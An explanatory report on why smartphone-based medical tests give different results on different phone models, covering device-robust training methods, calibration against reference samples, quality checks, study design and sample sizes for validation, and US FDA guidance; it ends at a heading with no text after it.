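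Tests that rely only on timing can still give different results on different phones, as the pinching test shows. After each successful pinch, the phone has to display a new shape and then register the next touch. Kriara and colleagues estimate that this delay can differ by up to 100 milliseconds between phones. Over about 31 pinches, the difference adds up to as much as 3 seconds, or roughly three pinches in a 30-second test. That is almost exactly the gap between iPhones and Android devices. The delay is too small to explain the 11–15% difference among the four iPhone models, which is about five or six pinches, so differences in screen size or owners may also have contributed. The researchers suggest measuring the time between the first and second finger touching the screen, because both touches have the same delay and it cancels out.

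Blood pressure estimates are vulnerable to differences between devices because they depend on the size and shape of the pulse wave. Calibration can cancel a constant error for one person on one device, but only until the person or the device changes. Measurements of sway while standing also depend on the size of the signal, which is so small that sensor noise could make up a good part of it. Models that take in the whole signal are vulnerable too, whatever they predict, because their input includes its size and shape.

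Detecting irregular heartbeats is harder than measuring pulse rate, although the sensor is the same. Pulse rate is an average over many beats, but detecting an irregular rhythm depends on the individual gaps between them. At 30 frames a second, each frame covers 33 milliseconds, so one dropped frame can look like an irregular beat. The good pulse results for the AuraLife app do not show how well it works for people with irregular heartbeats, because Plante excluded them, as the reference monitor was not validated for them.

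## Can the software be made less dependent on the phone?

A step counter handles differences between phones by discarding most of the signal. A test that needs the colour of a rash or the fine detail of a breath sound can't discard that much. Its developer can instead train the model to depend less on any one device, correct each measurement against a known reference, or reject recordings that are too poor to use.

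### Training on more devices

The most direct remedy is to collect training data on many phones, so that a model gains little from learning the quirks of one. In Zambia, Zhang and colleagues found that a cough model trained on three phones did better on a recorder not used in training than models trained on a single phone, though it barely beat the best single-phone model.

The method assumes that a new phone will resemble those in the training data, and that the disease is about equally common among the people recorded on each phone. The second assumption failed in the CODA tuberculosis data. The method is also expensive, because adding a phone requires data from patients with confirmed diagnoses.

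### Simulating other devices

Developers can avoid some of that cost by altering existing recordings to approximate what another microphone would have recorded. They use that microphone's impulse response, which is what it records when it picks up a single sharp click. If h is the impulse response and x the original recording, the new recording y is y[n] = h[0]·x[n] + h[1]·x[n−1] + h[2]·x[n−2] + …, so each new value is a weighted sum of the current and earlier values of x.

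Morocutti, Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification via Impulse Response Augmentation*, tried this with 66 measured microphones, many of them vintage models. Their network had a non-medical task, which was to identify whether a short clip came from, say, a bus, a tram or a park. Most of the training clips came from one recorder. On three devices absent from the training data, a network trained in the ordinary way was right 48.3% of the time. Simulating the microphones raised this to 52.9%, and adding a version of MixStyle, explained below, raised it to 59.3%. Accuracy on the main recorder fell slightly, from 70.8% to 69.2%. But the three devices absent from training were also simulated, which favours a method that works by simulation.

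A much larger network in the same study had already been trained on YouTube clips recorded on many kinds of devices. On longer clips, it reached 74.3% on the unseen devices without the two methods, while the smaller network reached 61.3% without them and 68.7% with them. The methods added less than one point to the larger network's score. Its size must have helped, but the real variety in its training data probably did too.

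An impulse response cannot reproduce a phone's automatic gain control or noise suppression, because both change with the sound being recorded. For photographs, developers can randomly vary the tint, brightness, sharpness and compression of the training images. However, a model trained on randomly tinted rashes may learn to ignore redness, even when redness is the sign it should detect.

### MixStyle

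MixStyle alters training examples inside the network. According to *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the average and spread of each channel of numbers in the early layers of an image network mostly reflect a picture's "style", such as its colour and texture. MixStyle gives one example a blend of its own style and another's.

Let x be the numbers in one channel for one example, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and let x̃ be the same channel for a second example. MixStyle draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and computes:

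γ = λσ(x) + (1 − λ)σ(x̃)

β = λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(x̃)

MixStyle(x) = γ · (x − μ(x))/σ(x) + β

Suppose a channel has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 for a phone recording, and mean 10 and standard deviation 1 for a stethoscope recording. With λ = 0.75, the blended mean is 5.5 and the blended standard deviation is 1.75. A value of 6 in the phone recording, one standard deviation above its mean, becomes 5.5 + 1.75 = 7.25, which is one standard deviation above the new mean. Blending changes the channel's level and scale but preserves the pattern within it. Zhou and colleagues apply the step to about half the training batches and switch it off once the model is in use.

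"Domain Generalization with MixStyle" trained networks on three kinds of picture (such as photographs, cartoons and paintings) and tested them on a fourth. MixStyle raised average accuracy from 79.5% to 82.8%, or to 83.7% when it always blended pictures of different kinds. Applying it to the last block of the network as well lowered accuracy to 75.6%, below the accuracy without MixStyle. The averages in that block hold information about a picture's category, so blending them mixes up the categories.

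A microphone that exaggerates some frequencies raises their average level in a spectrogram. MixStyle, applied in the early layers of a network, can teach a model to disregard that difference. But a continuous wheeze also raises the average level at its own frequency, so the model may learn to disregard the wheeze too.

### iMedic

iMedic is a phone app for checking children's lungs at home. Jeong, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *iMedic*, recorded 707 children at a Seoul hospital with an electronic stethoscope, and then 195 children with the microphone of an iPhone 13 held against the chest or back. They had 13,023 stethoscope clips but only 1,298 phone clips, each about three seconds long. To make the two comparable, they converted the phone clips to the stethoscope's frequency range. Their version of MixStyle worked frequency by frequency and blended only clips from different devices with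 the same label, normal or abnormal, which reduces the danger of blending away the disease.

| Training data | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stethoscope | Stethoscope | 87.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Stethoscope | Phone | 86.3% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Phone | Phone | 75.9% | 84.9% | 80.4% |
| Both | Phone | 79.2% | 91.6% | 85.4% |
| Both, with MixStyle | Phone | 83.3% | 90.3% | 86.9% |

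The stethoscope model lost almost 10 points on phone recordings, nearly all of it in specificity, because it flagged many normal clips as abnormal. The final model regained most of that. Jeong and colleagues credit MixStyle, but pooling the two sets of recordings had already brought the score to 85.4%. MixStyle added 1.5 points, which could be chance, since scores varied by more than 3 points between the five groups of test data.

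All the phone recordings came from one phone model at one hospital, so the experiment can't show how the app would do on another model, such as a Samsung. It does show that a large stethoscope collection can make up for a small phone collection, but that benefit may not recur. Jeong and Kim had more than twice as many phone recordings, from children in Seoul, and gained nothing from adding stethoscope data until they changed the training method.

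### Removing the traces of a device

Some methods try to remove device information instead of varying it. *Device Invariant Deep Neural Networks for Pulmonary Audio Event Detection* proposes normalising each frequency band separately, which cancels a microphone's fixed tendency to record some frequencies more strongly than others. In adversarial training, developers add a second classifier that predicts the device from the model's internal features. They train this classifier to identify the device more accurately, while training the model to produce features that make the device harder to identify but remain useful for the diagnosis.

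Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used adversarial training in *A device-invariant multi-modal learning framework for respiratory disease classification*, with coughs from 12,378 adult outpatients at four clinical centres. The training included a penalty that pushes the model to work equally well on every device. They kept recordings from the same device and centre together when splitting the data, so no test device appeared in training. The model's performance held steady on unseen devices, while versions without adversarial training got worse. The ROC-AUC was above 0.96 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways, and above 0.84 for lower respiratory infections.

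This is a far better test of unseen devices than iMedic's, but the high scores are weak evidence of what the model can detect from the cough alone, because it also received each person's age, smoking history and symptoms. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease mostly affects older people who have smoked, so those answers, which don't depend on the phone, could account for much of the 0.96. The four centres also belonged to one project. The tuberculosis models that failed in Peru and Nairobi had looked better on their own data, so this method still needs a trial on coughs recorded by another team.

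Adversarial training limits accuracy when the disease is more common among people recorded on some phones than on others. Suppose half the training data come from a phone on which 48% of people have tuberculosis and half from one on which 16% do, the rates for two of the phones in CODA. If the features contain no information about the phone, their distribution is the same on both phones, so the model must flag the same share of people on each. A perfect test would flag 48% on one and 16% on the other. The model's error rates on the two phones therefore add up to at least 32 percentage points, so it is wrong for at least 16% of people overall. Developers can avoid this by first balancing the data so that the disease is equally common on every phone.

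Device information can remain in the features used to classify lung sounds even after a strong correction. *Mitigating Stethoscope-Induced Shortcuts in Respiratory Sound Classification under Federated Domain Generalization* (2026) tested the features of a general-purpose audio network on two collections of recordings made with three devices. A simple classifier identified the device 93.5% of the time and the type of lung sound 72.9% of the time. After a correction that suppressed the main device-related components, it identified the device 69.5% of the time and the type of lung sound 72.0% of the time. Always answering "normal" would be right about 67% of the time, so the 0.9-point loss was roughly a sixth of the features' small improvement over that baseline.

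The same study trained models on data from two of the devices and tested them on data from the third. The score is again the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a program that always answers "normal" gets 50.

| Method | Unseen AKG C417L | Unseen Meditron | Unseen Yunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audio network | 54.0 | 61.9 | 48.4 |
| Network that also reads a text description of the patient | 50.3 | 52.3 | 62.2 |
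| The same, trained to hide device and recording site | 50.2 | 51.5 | 60.4 |
| The same, with random sound filters and other changes | 52.8 | 54.6 | 65.7 |

The third row shows the adversarial method from *Empowering Multimodal Respiratory Sound Classification* (2025), which did no better than the network it was meant to improve. The retest may have been unfair because each simulated hospital held recordings from only one device, and a classifier that sees only one device can't learn to tell devices apart.

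The new method, in the last row, beat the others built on the same network, and most of the gain came from its random filters. But the ordinary network did better on two of the three devices, and on the AKG device the new method correctly identified only 14% of abnormal sounds. The test was hard because there were only two training devices and the patients changed along with the equipment, but it was realistic for a developer with data from a couple of phones.

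### Correcting against a known sample

A reference is an object or sample with a known value that the phone measures as well as the patient's. For a chemical test, two references are enough for a simple correction. Suppose an app estimates bilirubin, a yellow pigment that builds up in liver disease, from the colour of a treated blood sample. On a new phone it reads 0.6 for a blank that contains none, and 12.6 for a standard solution of 10 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A patient's sample reads 7.8. The corrected value is

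10 × (7.8 − 0.6)/(12.6 − 0.6) = 6.0 mg/dL.

The blank corrects a constant error, and the standard corrects an error of scale. The developer does not have to retrain the software or collect data from patients who have used that phone.

In *Smartphone-integrated portable microfluidic platform for liver biomarker quantification using deep learning*, Ingole, Palekar and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs from a Samsung M51 and compared that phone with a Moto G60 and a OnePlus Nord. After recalibration with a blank and a 10 mg/dL standard, the average deviation from the expected concentrations was under 3% across the three phones.

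Each phone photographed the liquid inside a closed black box under a constant LED light. The researchers also fixed the exposure and white balance and turned off the automatic adjustments, including tone mapping, which removed much of the variation before the correction began. Correcting photos taken on a user's phone at home would be much harder.

Agreement with a laboratory was also looser than agreement between phones. Ingole and colleagues compared their system with a commercial analyser on 20 readings, five for each of four liver markers. All 20 were too high, by about 5% on average. For the two enzymes, eight of the ten readings were too high by almost the same amount, about 4.7 units. That is within the 10% the researchers allow, but a good reference should remove a steady excess like this. The correlation they report, above 0.999, would not reveal it, because adding a constant to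 every reading leaves a correlation unchanged.

A two-point correction assumes that the phone's readings rise in a straight line with the true value, but tone mapping makes the relationship curved. For example, a phone might read c + 0.02c(10 − c) for a true concentration c. It would read exactly 0 for the blank and 10 for the standard, so the correction would change nothing. But it would read a true concentration of 5 as 5.5, and a true concentration of 20, the top of Ingole and colleagues' range, as 16.

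More references can reveal a curve in the response. *An All-in-One Sustainable Smartphone Paper Biosensor for Water Toxicity Monitoring* (Nazir, Gregucci and colleagues, 2025) describes a paper disc holding bacteria that glow less in toxic water. Six outer wells hold standard solutions, and the sample goes in the middle. The app fits a curve through the six standards and uses it to calculate the sample's toxicity. All seven wells are in the same photograph, so they share the phone's exposure, white balance and compression, and the app recalibrates with each photograph. The team reports accurate results from phones with different cameras, even though exposure times ranged from 8 to 30 seconds. But it took the pictures in a dark box, and water on paper is simpler to measure than skin.

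A colour card applies the same idea to ordinary photographs. The card has printed patches of known colours. Software finds the adjustment that brings the patches in the photograph closest to their true values, then applies it to the whole picture. The Minuteful kidney test, a home urine test that people read with a phone, uses a colour card and also checks the image.

### What a card cannot correct

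A calibration card can only correct changes that affect it and the patient alike. If the card is in the light and the mole is in shadow, the adjustment will be wrong for the mole. Phones that brighten faces or smooth skin process the skin differently from the card. Printed ink and skin also reflect light differently across the spectrum, so two sensors may record the same color for the ink but different colors for the skin.

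A colour card also cannot restore information missing from the photo, such as the colour of skin where a bright reflection has pushed the pixels to their maximum value, or the fine lines at a mole's edge that noise reduction has removed. A faded or badly printed card adds its own error.

Sound has no equally convenient reference, because a phone's loudspeaker distorts a test tone before the microphone picks it up. Many blood pressure devices are calibrated with a single cuff reading, which can't show whether the device exaggerates or understates a rise in pressure.

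### Rejecting poor recordings

A quality check measures a few properties of a picture or recording before the model processes it. For a photograph, the software may measure how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, because blur makes these changes more gradual. For a cough, it can compare the loudness of the cough with that of the background. If a value falls outside set limits, the app asks for another attempt or gives no result.

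Live guidance is meant to prevent poor recordings and pictures. The iMedic app shows parents four places to hold the phone and records for ten seconds at each. Twelve parents tried it and gave it a good average usability score of 78 out of 100, though some asked for a vibration or sound to mark the start and end of recording. The questionnaire measured ease of use, not recording quality. Clinicians had also removed noisy and unclear clips from the data used to train and test the model, so its accuracy applies to recordings that an expert had already approved. CaptureTumor's home users also had guidance, and some of their pictures were still unusable.

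Rejecting poor pictures can make a test look better while it finds fewer cases. Suppose 200 people with a disease and 2,000 without it photograph themselves, and 20% of the pictures in each group are poor. The test has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity on good pictures, and 45% sensitivity and 60% specificity on poor ones. Suppose also that one version of the app allows a second attempt, and half of the people whose pictures were rejected then take a good one.

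| What the app does with poor pictures | Cases found | Sick people told they are healthy | False alarms | People without a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses them anyway | 170 | 30 | 320 | 0 |
| Rejects them | 152 | 8 | 160 | 440 |
| Rejects them and allows a second attempt | 171 | 9 | 180 | 220 |

With rejection, the study's reported sensitivity is 95% instead of 85%, but the test finds 18 fewer cases. In this example, it would find as many cases as before only if about 89% of people ended up with a usable picture (85/95). With the extra attempt, 90% do, which is just enough.

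There is still a strong argument for rejection, which reduces the number of sick people who receive false reassurance from 30 to 8. The 40 sick people whose pictures the app rejects at least know that they have no answer. If 18 of them see a doctor who finds the disease, rejection leads to as many detected cases as analysing every picture, with half the false alarms. Whether they go depends on what the app tells them and whether a doctor is within reach.

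Rejection also affects some phones more than others, as happened with Floodlight's Android users. A sharp, well-lit picture passes the check even if the phone has shifted its colours, so the phone in the earlier example that added 0.5 to every score could pass every time.

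## How should a study show that a test works on phones it did not include?

Only a comparison with confirmed diagnoses, not a quality check, can show that a test gives right answers on a particular phone. No developer can make that comparison on every phone, so a study has to measure the test's accuracy on some phones and draw a conclusion about the rest.

### Stages of evidence

Many researchers who evaluate health sensors follow the V3 framework, which Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) set out in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*. They wrote it mainly for trials of new medicines that measure patients' health with wearables and phones, but intend it for anyone who uses digital measurements. According to *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation* (2025), it has become the international standard for this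 purpose.

Engineers verify a sensor on a laboratory bench before anyone uses the product. They give the sensor a known input and compare its output with that input. For example, they might mount an accelerometer on a shaking table with a known acceleration, then check that its readings are accurate and consistent over time, and that separate sensors agree. They decide in advance how much error they will accept.

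Analytical validation requires human participants. Software uses the sensor's readings to calculate a measure of the body, such as walking speed, and researchers compare it with a trusted reference, such as a motion-capture system. Clinical validation then tests whether the measure identifies or predicts a condition in the people and setting the product is for, since even a perfect measure of walking speed might be no use for predicting dementia.

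Bakker, Barge and colleagues (2025) added usability validation to the V3 framework in *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability*. Researchers list the people who will use the product and the mistakes they could make with it, try prototypes on small groups, and then give the finished product to a representative group who use it without help from staff. Bakker and colleagues cite a study of early Parkinson's disease in which half the participants had no tremor data because an accidental change to the devices' permissions, not a sensor fault, stopped the watch from passing on its data.

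V3 seems to let developers of phone software avoid testing every phone. Goldsack and colleagues write that, once someone has verified a sensor, medical software can run on data from any suitable sensor. But often only the manufacturer can verify a sensor, because outsiders cannot access the data in their earliest form. Goldsack and colleagues also found no specific standards for motion and optical sensors, which leaves the criteria largely to the manufacturer. A phone manufacturer has little reason to verify its camera for another company's mole app. Published studies reflect this gap. Among the publications that *Digital Health Technologies for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* surveyed, only three reported verification, while 69% reported clinical validation, 34% analytical validation and 19% usability or feasibility.

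For many camera and sound tests, it is also unclear what to verify. A pulse app needs frames at a steady rate, which an engineer can check. But a neural network that assesses skin photos turns the whole picture into a risk score, with no measurement of the body in between to compare with a reference. Its developer has to rely on clinical validation, the most expensive stage to repeat for each phone.

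The table applies the framework to the differences between phones.

| Difference between phones | Stage | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise, lost frames, touchscreen delay, microphone response | Verification | Play a known signal to many phones |
| White balance, sharpening, noise suppression | Verification if the data are accessible, otherwise analytical or clinical validation | Record the same scene, sound or person with many phones |
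| A shift in the model's scores | Clinical validation | Measure sensitivity and specificity on each phone at one threshold |
| Owners who differ in age, health or skin colour | Clinical validation | Recruit intended users and give each person several phones |
| Grip, position of the flash, screen size, permissions | Usability validation | Watch what happens when people use their own phones unaided |

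### Choosing the phones

A developer should start with the phones that intended users own in the countries where the app will be sold. A few best-selling models may cover a large share of users, but the rest are spread across many rarer models, as in Floodlight Open.

The study should also include phones at known technical extremes, such as the lowest frame rate, the smallest camera sensor and the oldest operating system the app supports. If a test gets steadily worse as the frame rate falls but still passes at the lowest one, it should also pass at higher ones. The LG Nexus 5X, which drops frames, would be a good choice for a pulse app. This reasoning applies only to properties where one extreme is known to be worse, which excludes colour processing, because one phone may make skin redder and another yellower, and a model could fail on either.

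The study must include some phones that the developer did not use to train the model or set the threshold, because a good result on a phone used for either is weak evidence about other phones. The developer should therefore fix the model, the threshold and the quality check before the study begins. Researchers should also record each phone's operating system version.

### Several phones for each person

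Suppose a skin app finds 92% of cancers among iPhone owners and 84% among Samsung owners. The phones may have caused the gap, or the Samsung owners may have had smaller, earlier cancers. Using both phones on each mark at the same visit rules out the second explanation.

Several phones can record the same cough at once, as in Zambia, but researchers should swap the phones' positions so that no phone is always the closest. Phones take photographs one after another, so researchers should randomize the order of the phones for each person. Otherwise, a change during the visit could look like a difference between phones.

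Each participant can test only some of the phones in a study, as in Google's pulse study, since few people would put up with using 20 in one visit. A statistical model can still compare two phone models that no single person used together if other participants link them, for example when some people used phones A and C and others used B and C.

Researchers can also test each participant on their own phone and then on a reference phone lent to everyone. The study then includes phone models roughly in proportion to how many people own them, with their scratched lenses, thick cases and overdue updates. Comparing each phone's result with the reference phone's result for the same person largely cancels out differences between owners. But most models will appear only once or twice, so the study can estimate how much phones vary, but not how well any one rare model works.

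### Unaided users and failed attempts

When trained staff take the pictures, a study measures what the phone and the model can do at their best. A home test also depends on how well first-time users take them. Bakker and colleagues recommend that participants in the final usability study work independently, without prompts or feedback, and that researchers set numerical pass marks beforehand.

Small usability studies can miss problems that affect only some phones. An old rule of thumb is that 5 to 10 users are enough to uncover 80% of mistakes, but Bakker and colleagues warn that groups this small are not diverse enough to show whether the results hold for other users. Suppose 5% of users own a brand on which the flash is too far from the lens for one finger to cover both. Ten randomly chosen users would include none of them about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

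For each phone, researchers should report how many people tried the test, how many got a result and how many attempts it took. They should report sensitivity both among everyone who tried and among those with a usable recording. They should also count people whose phones could not run the app, whom a study will miss if it recruits only people who have already installed it.

### The average phone and the worst phone

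Pooling can hide a bad phone, as in the earlier worked example, and even a precise average is a poor guide to how the test will perform on the next phone. Suppose sensitivity across ten randomly chosen phones averages 90%, with a standard deviation between phones of 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all phones runs from about 88% to 92%. A user owns one phone, so the range that matters to them is the one for a single new phone. That range is much wider, from about 83% to 97%, because it allows for the variation between phones as well as the uncertainty in the average. Both calculations assume that sensitivities follow a bell curve and ignore the error in measuring each one.

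Reporting the worst phone's result corrects for this, but that result may be low partly by chance. If ten phones all had a true sensitivity of 90%, and researchers tested each on a different group of 139 sick people, the lowest result would typically be about 86%. Researchers can check this by testing the worst phone again on new people. Dropping it without saying so and reporting the other nine would make the test look better than it is.

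### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Both the test-strip study and Floodlight Open found few significant differences between phones. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In a small study, chance can produce large differences, so even a difference caused by a serious fault may not be significant.

To show that two phones agree, researchers must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would accept. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference and conclude that the phones are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The table shows three invented studies that compare an established phone with a new one on the same sick people, with a margin of 5 percentage points.

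| Sick people | Found only with the old phone | Found only with the new phone | Loss of sensitivity | 95% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 10 points | −1.6 to 21.6 | No | Not shown |
| 400 | 16 | 12 | 1 point | −1.6 to 3.6 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 2 points | 0.8 to 3.2 | Yes | Yes |

People whose disease both phones found, or both missed, do not affect the loss. In the study of 40, the loss is (5 − 1)/40, or 10 points. The new phone could be more than 20 points worse, yet a report could truthfully say the difference was not significant. In the largest study, the difference is real but too small to matter by the standard the researchers chose.

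The margin is a medical judgement, and a study should set one for sensitivity and another for specificity, because the same loss can have very different consequences. Among 10,000 people of whom 1% have the disease, a 5-point loss of sensitivity causes five more missed cases, while a 5-point loss of specificity causes 495 more false alarms. For a cancer test, the five missed cases may well be worse. For a disease that is rarely urgent, the false alarms could be worse.

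Goldsack and colleagues warn against validating each new generation of a product against the one before it, because the errors compound. If each new phone can be 2 points worse than its predecessor and still pass, the fifth successor could be 10 points worse than the original. A study should always compare a new phone's results with confirmed diagnoses or with results from the phone used in the original study.

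### How many people?

The number of people with the disease in a study determines how precisely it can estimate sensitivity. For a 95% confidence interval that extends d on either side of an expected sensitivity p, the usual formula for that number is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d². With p = 0.90 and d = 0.05, n = 3.84 × 0.09/0.0025 = 138.3, so the study needs 139 people with the disease. If 5% of participants have it, the study must enroll 139/0.05 = 2,780 people.

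Testing one phone would take 2,780 participants, and testing ten phones with a separate group for each would take 27,800. If the same people used all ten, 2,780 would be enough, but each would have to do the test ten times.

If a test's true sensitivity is 90%, a study with 139 sick people will fail to show that sensitivity is at least 85% about half the time, because the lower end of the confidence interval will fall below 85%. Raising the chance of success to 80% takes about twice as many sick people (283).

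Testing both phones on the same people also makes it easier to show equivalence. Suppose two phones both have 90% sensitivity but give different answers for 10% of sick people. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new phone is less than 5 points worse, a study needs about 314 sick people if each uses both phones. With a separate group for each phone, it needs about 1,130 in total. The difference in sample size shrinks if the phones disagree more often.

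Recruiting in a specialist clinic reduces the number of participants needed. If 40% of the clinic's patients have the disease, 348 patients would include about 139 cases. But clinic patients often have more obvious disease, and a small shift in colour or loudness mostly changes the result for people near the threshold. A study full of obvious cases would therefore underestimate how much the phone affects results, so researchers should include early and faint cases too.

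Comparing the model's scores instead of its yes-or-no results can reveal some faults with far fewer people. In the earlier example, a phone added 0.5 to every score. If two phones' scores for the same person normally differ with a standard deviation of 0.5, 30 people are enough to estimate the average shift to within about 0.18. The comparison doesn't require confirmed diagnoses. It can give an early warning but can't replace a clinical study, because a phone might blur the signs of disease and lower only sick people's scores.

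### How many phones?

If a test would fail on a share p of all phone models, the chance that it passes on all n randomly chosen models is (1 − p)ⁿ. When every phone in a study passes, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For four phones, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 52.7%.

| Phones tested, all passing | Share of models that could still fail (95% upper bound) |
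|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Four passes are too few to rule out, on statistical grounds alone, that half of all models fail. PreemptiveAI, one of the phone-based products that the US regulator has reviewed, was tested on four phones.

The calculation assumes that the researchers drew the phones at random from all the models in question. In practice, they tend to use recent phones from well-known manufacturers, which are probably more likely to pass than a random model. Results from ten such phones apply only to phones of that kind, so the 26% bound does not cover other models. Phones chosen for their technical extremes are not a random sample either, though a pass on them may be more convincing. A study can use a random sample for the statistics and add a few difficult phones as a stress test.

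The bound also depends on how the researchers draw the sample. Choosing models at random from a list gives a bound on the share of models that are bad. Choosing users at random and testing whatever phone they own gives a bound on the share of users with a bad phone, which is usually more useful. Neither bound covers phones not yet on sale.

The formula also assumes that a bad phone always fails. If the study of each phone has only an 80% chance of detecting a fault, the bounds rise to 66% for four phones, 32% for ten and 6% for 59. Good phones can also fail by chance. If each has a 90% chance of passing, all 59 would pass in only about one in 500 studies. Allowing one failure while keeping the 5% bound requires 93 phones.

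### When fewer phones are enough

Most developers couldn't afford a clinical study with 59 phones. They may not need one if they can show that the differences between phone models don't affect their test.

Phone models share parts. If a movement test depended only on the gyroscope, and every phone on the market used one of five gyroscope chips, testing one phone with each chip would cover the whole market without sampling. This approach works only if the variation between phones comes from the shared part. It suits cameras poorly because much of their variation comes from software.

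A physical argument can cover phones that share no parts with those tested. Pulse rate is the best example because it depends only on counting beats. The developer can use the argument to work out what could go wrong, such as dropped frames or a moving finger, and then test it by causing those faults on purpose. The team might remove more and more frames from good recordings until the pulse rate becomes wrong, set a limit well short of that point, and have the app give no reading beyond the limit. Testing a few phones at the extremes could then confirm that the limit works.

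Developers cannot make a comparable argument for a network that takes in a whole picture of a rash, because they may not know which features of the picture the network uses, and therefore which properties of the camera matter.

### What reporting standards ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of 27 main items for reporting studies of diagnostic or prognostic models. It does not cover how to conduct them. Several items apply to phones. Researchers should describe how they measured the model's inputs, justify the number of participants, explain why they omitted any data, identify differences between the development and evaluation data, and describe how they handled variation in performance between clusters such as hospitals or countries. If they develop a model, they should also explain how users should handle poor-quality inputs.

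No checklist item mentions the model of the recording device. A careful researcher would treat phones as clusters and report results for each, but someone could complete the checklist and describe the device only as a "smartphone". The omission is understandable because the checklist covers every kind of prediction model, including those that use age and blood tests. Collins and colleagues also avoid the word "validated" because "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". This applies well to phone-based tests, since good results on last year's phones do not show that a test works on this year's.

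STARD-AI is a separate guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, the kind of study a phone test needs. It was published in September 2025, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It extends the 2015 STARD checklist, under which researchers were already supposed to describe a test in enough detail for others to repeat it and explain how they handled missing and inconclusive results. Strictly applied, those two requirements would cover the phone, its software version and failed attempts. But much of the earlier research on diagnostic AI was published without an AI-specific guideline, as *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* points out.

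Poor reporting can make data useless for finding out how a model behaves on different phones. In *Disease Prediction Using Machine Learning on Smartphone-Based Eye, Skin, and Voice Data*, Dawadi, Inoue and colleagues (2025) reviewed 49 studies. For some of the datasets behind these studies, they could say only that phones might have made the recordings.

### Participants' own phones in US trials

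US guidance deals with hardware more directly, though for a different purpose. FDA's *Digital Health Technologies for Remote Data Acquisition in Clinical Investigations* (2023) gives non-binding recommendations for trials of drugs and other medical products in which participants record data outside the clinic. It allows participants to use their own phones and wearables unless the trial needs a customised or highly specialised device. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, should set minimum technical and performance specifications for features such as the operating system, sensors and accuracy. The sponsor may add new models that meet these specifications during the trial. It should also make sure the technology remains suitable throughout, even if it does not control updates.

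A minimum specification works when researchers know which property of the device matters. Floodlight Open in effect had one, because it set a minimum rate of sensor readings. Nobody has established an equivalent figure for the colour of a rash.

The FDA also recommends that sponsors offer a device to people who do not have one, so that the trial does not exclude them. In a drug trial, this is fair and does little harm. In a study of a consumer test, lending phones could replace the oldest and cheapest models with better ones, so researchers should report results separately for people who used their own phones.

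Randomised trials can tolerate differences between phones that diagnostic tests cannot. If some phones count 5% too many steps, they do so in both the treated and untreated groups, so the comparison remains roughly fair. A diagnostic test on a photo of a mole taken at home has no comparison group to cancel the phone's error.

FDA's *Key Considerations for the Development and Use of Digitally Derived Measures*, published in August 2026, ties the amount of evidence to the measure's intended use. According to a summary by Becaris Publishing, a measure that serves as the main outcome of a pivotal trial should be validated in a new study of the intended population, with pass marks set in advance. An exploratory measure may rely on existing data. By the same reasoning, a test that tells people at home whether they might have cancer should be validated as strictly as the main outcome of a pivotal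 trial.

At a public meeting later that month, FDA officials said sponsors should plan for missing data and should not assume that clearing a device validates the trial outcome it measures (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA officials review best practices for validating digitally derived endpoints*). More guidance may follow. The agency asked for comments on these technologies in March, and industry groups want clearer rules and more flexibility (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Industry groups seek more flexibility for DHTs in clinical trials*).

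## What evidence has the US regulator accepted for phone-based tests?

The FDA publishes a letter for each device it clears, usually with a short summary of the evidence. For a phone-based test, these records show which phones the company tested and which phones people may use. Companies write most of the summaries, so a figure missing from one may still be in the file the FDA reviewed.

### Clearance, De Novo and special controls

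US law divides medical devices into three classes. General controls, such as registration, good manufacturing practice and truthful labelling, apply to all three. Class II devices must also meet special controls, requirements the FDA writes for a specific type of device. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding review. Any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, whatever its risk, until the FDA decides otherwise (FDA, *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Software for Optical Camera-Based Measurement*, 2023).

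Phone software usually leaves class III by one of two routes. For 510(k) clearance, a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The product can differ from the predicate, but the differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The evidence needed for clearance therefore depends partly on the predicate. If no suitable predicate exists, the company can make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to place a new kind of device in class I or II. If the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones.

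In March 2020, Oxehealth asked the FDA for De Novo classification of software that measures pulse and breathing from the video of a camera fixed in a patient's room. The FDA granted the request a year later and wrote a rule for such software, 21 CFR 870.2785. The agency identified three ways a patient could get delayed or wrong treatment: the software could make an error, the user could misread the result, or equipment outside the device (the phone, in a phone-based test) could fail to supply usable input.

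Under the special controls, a company that supplies software without a camera must specify the hardware the software needs and prove by testing that this hardware supplies adequate data. It must also describe how the sensor's characteristics affect the result. The clinical data must come from people like the intended users and compare the software with an accurate instrument that touches the patient. Results must be consistent across the data sources and data quality expected in use. The company must also study how users could take a bad measurement and warn them about causes such as movement and clothing.

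The rule sets no minimum number of phones and no maximum error. It also does not specify whether a company must identify its hardware by model or by technical properties.

### Named phones

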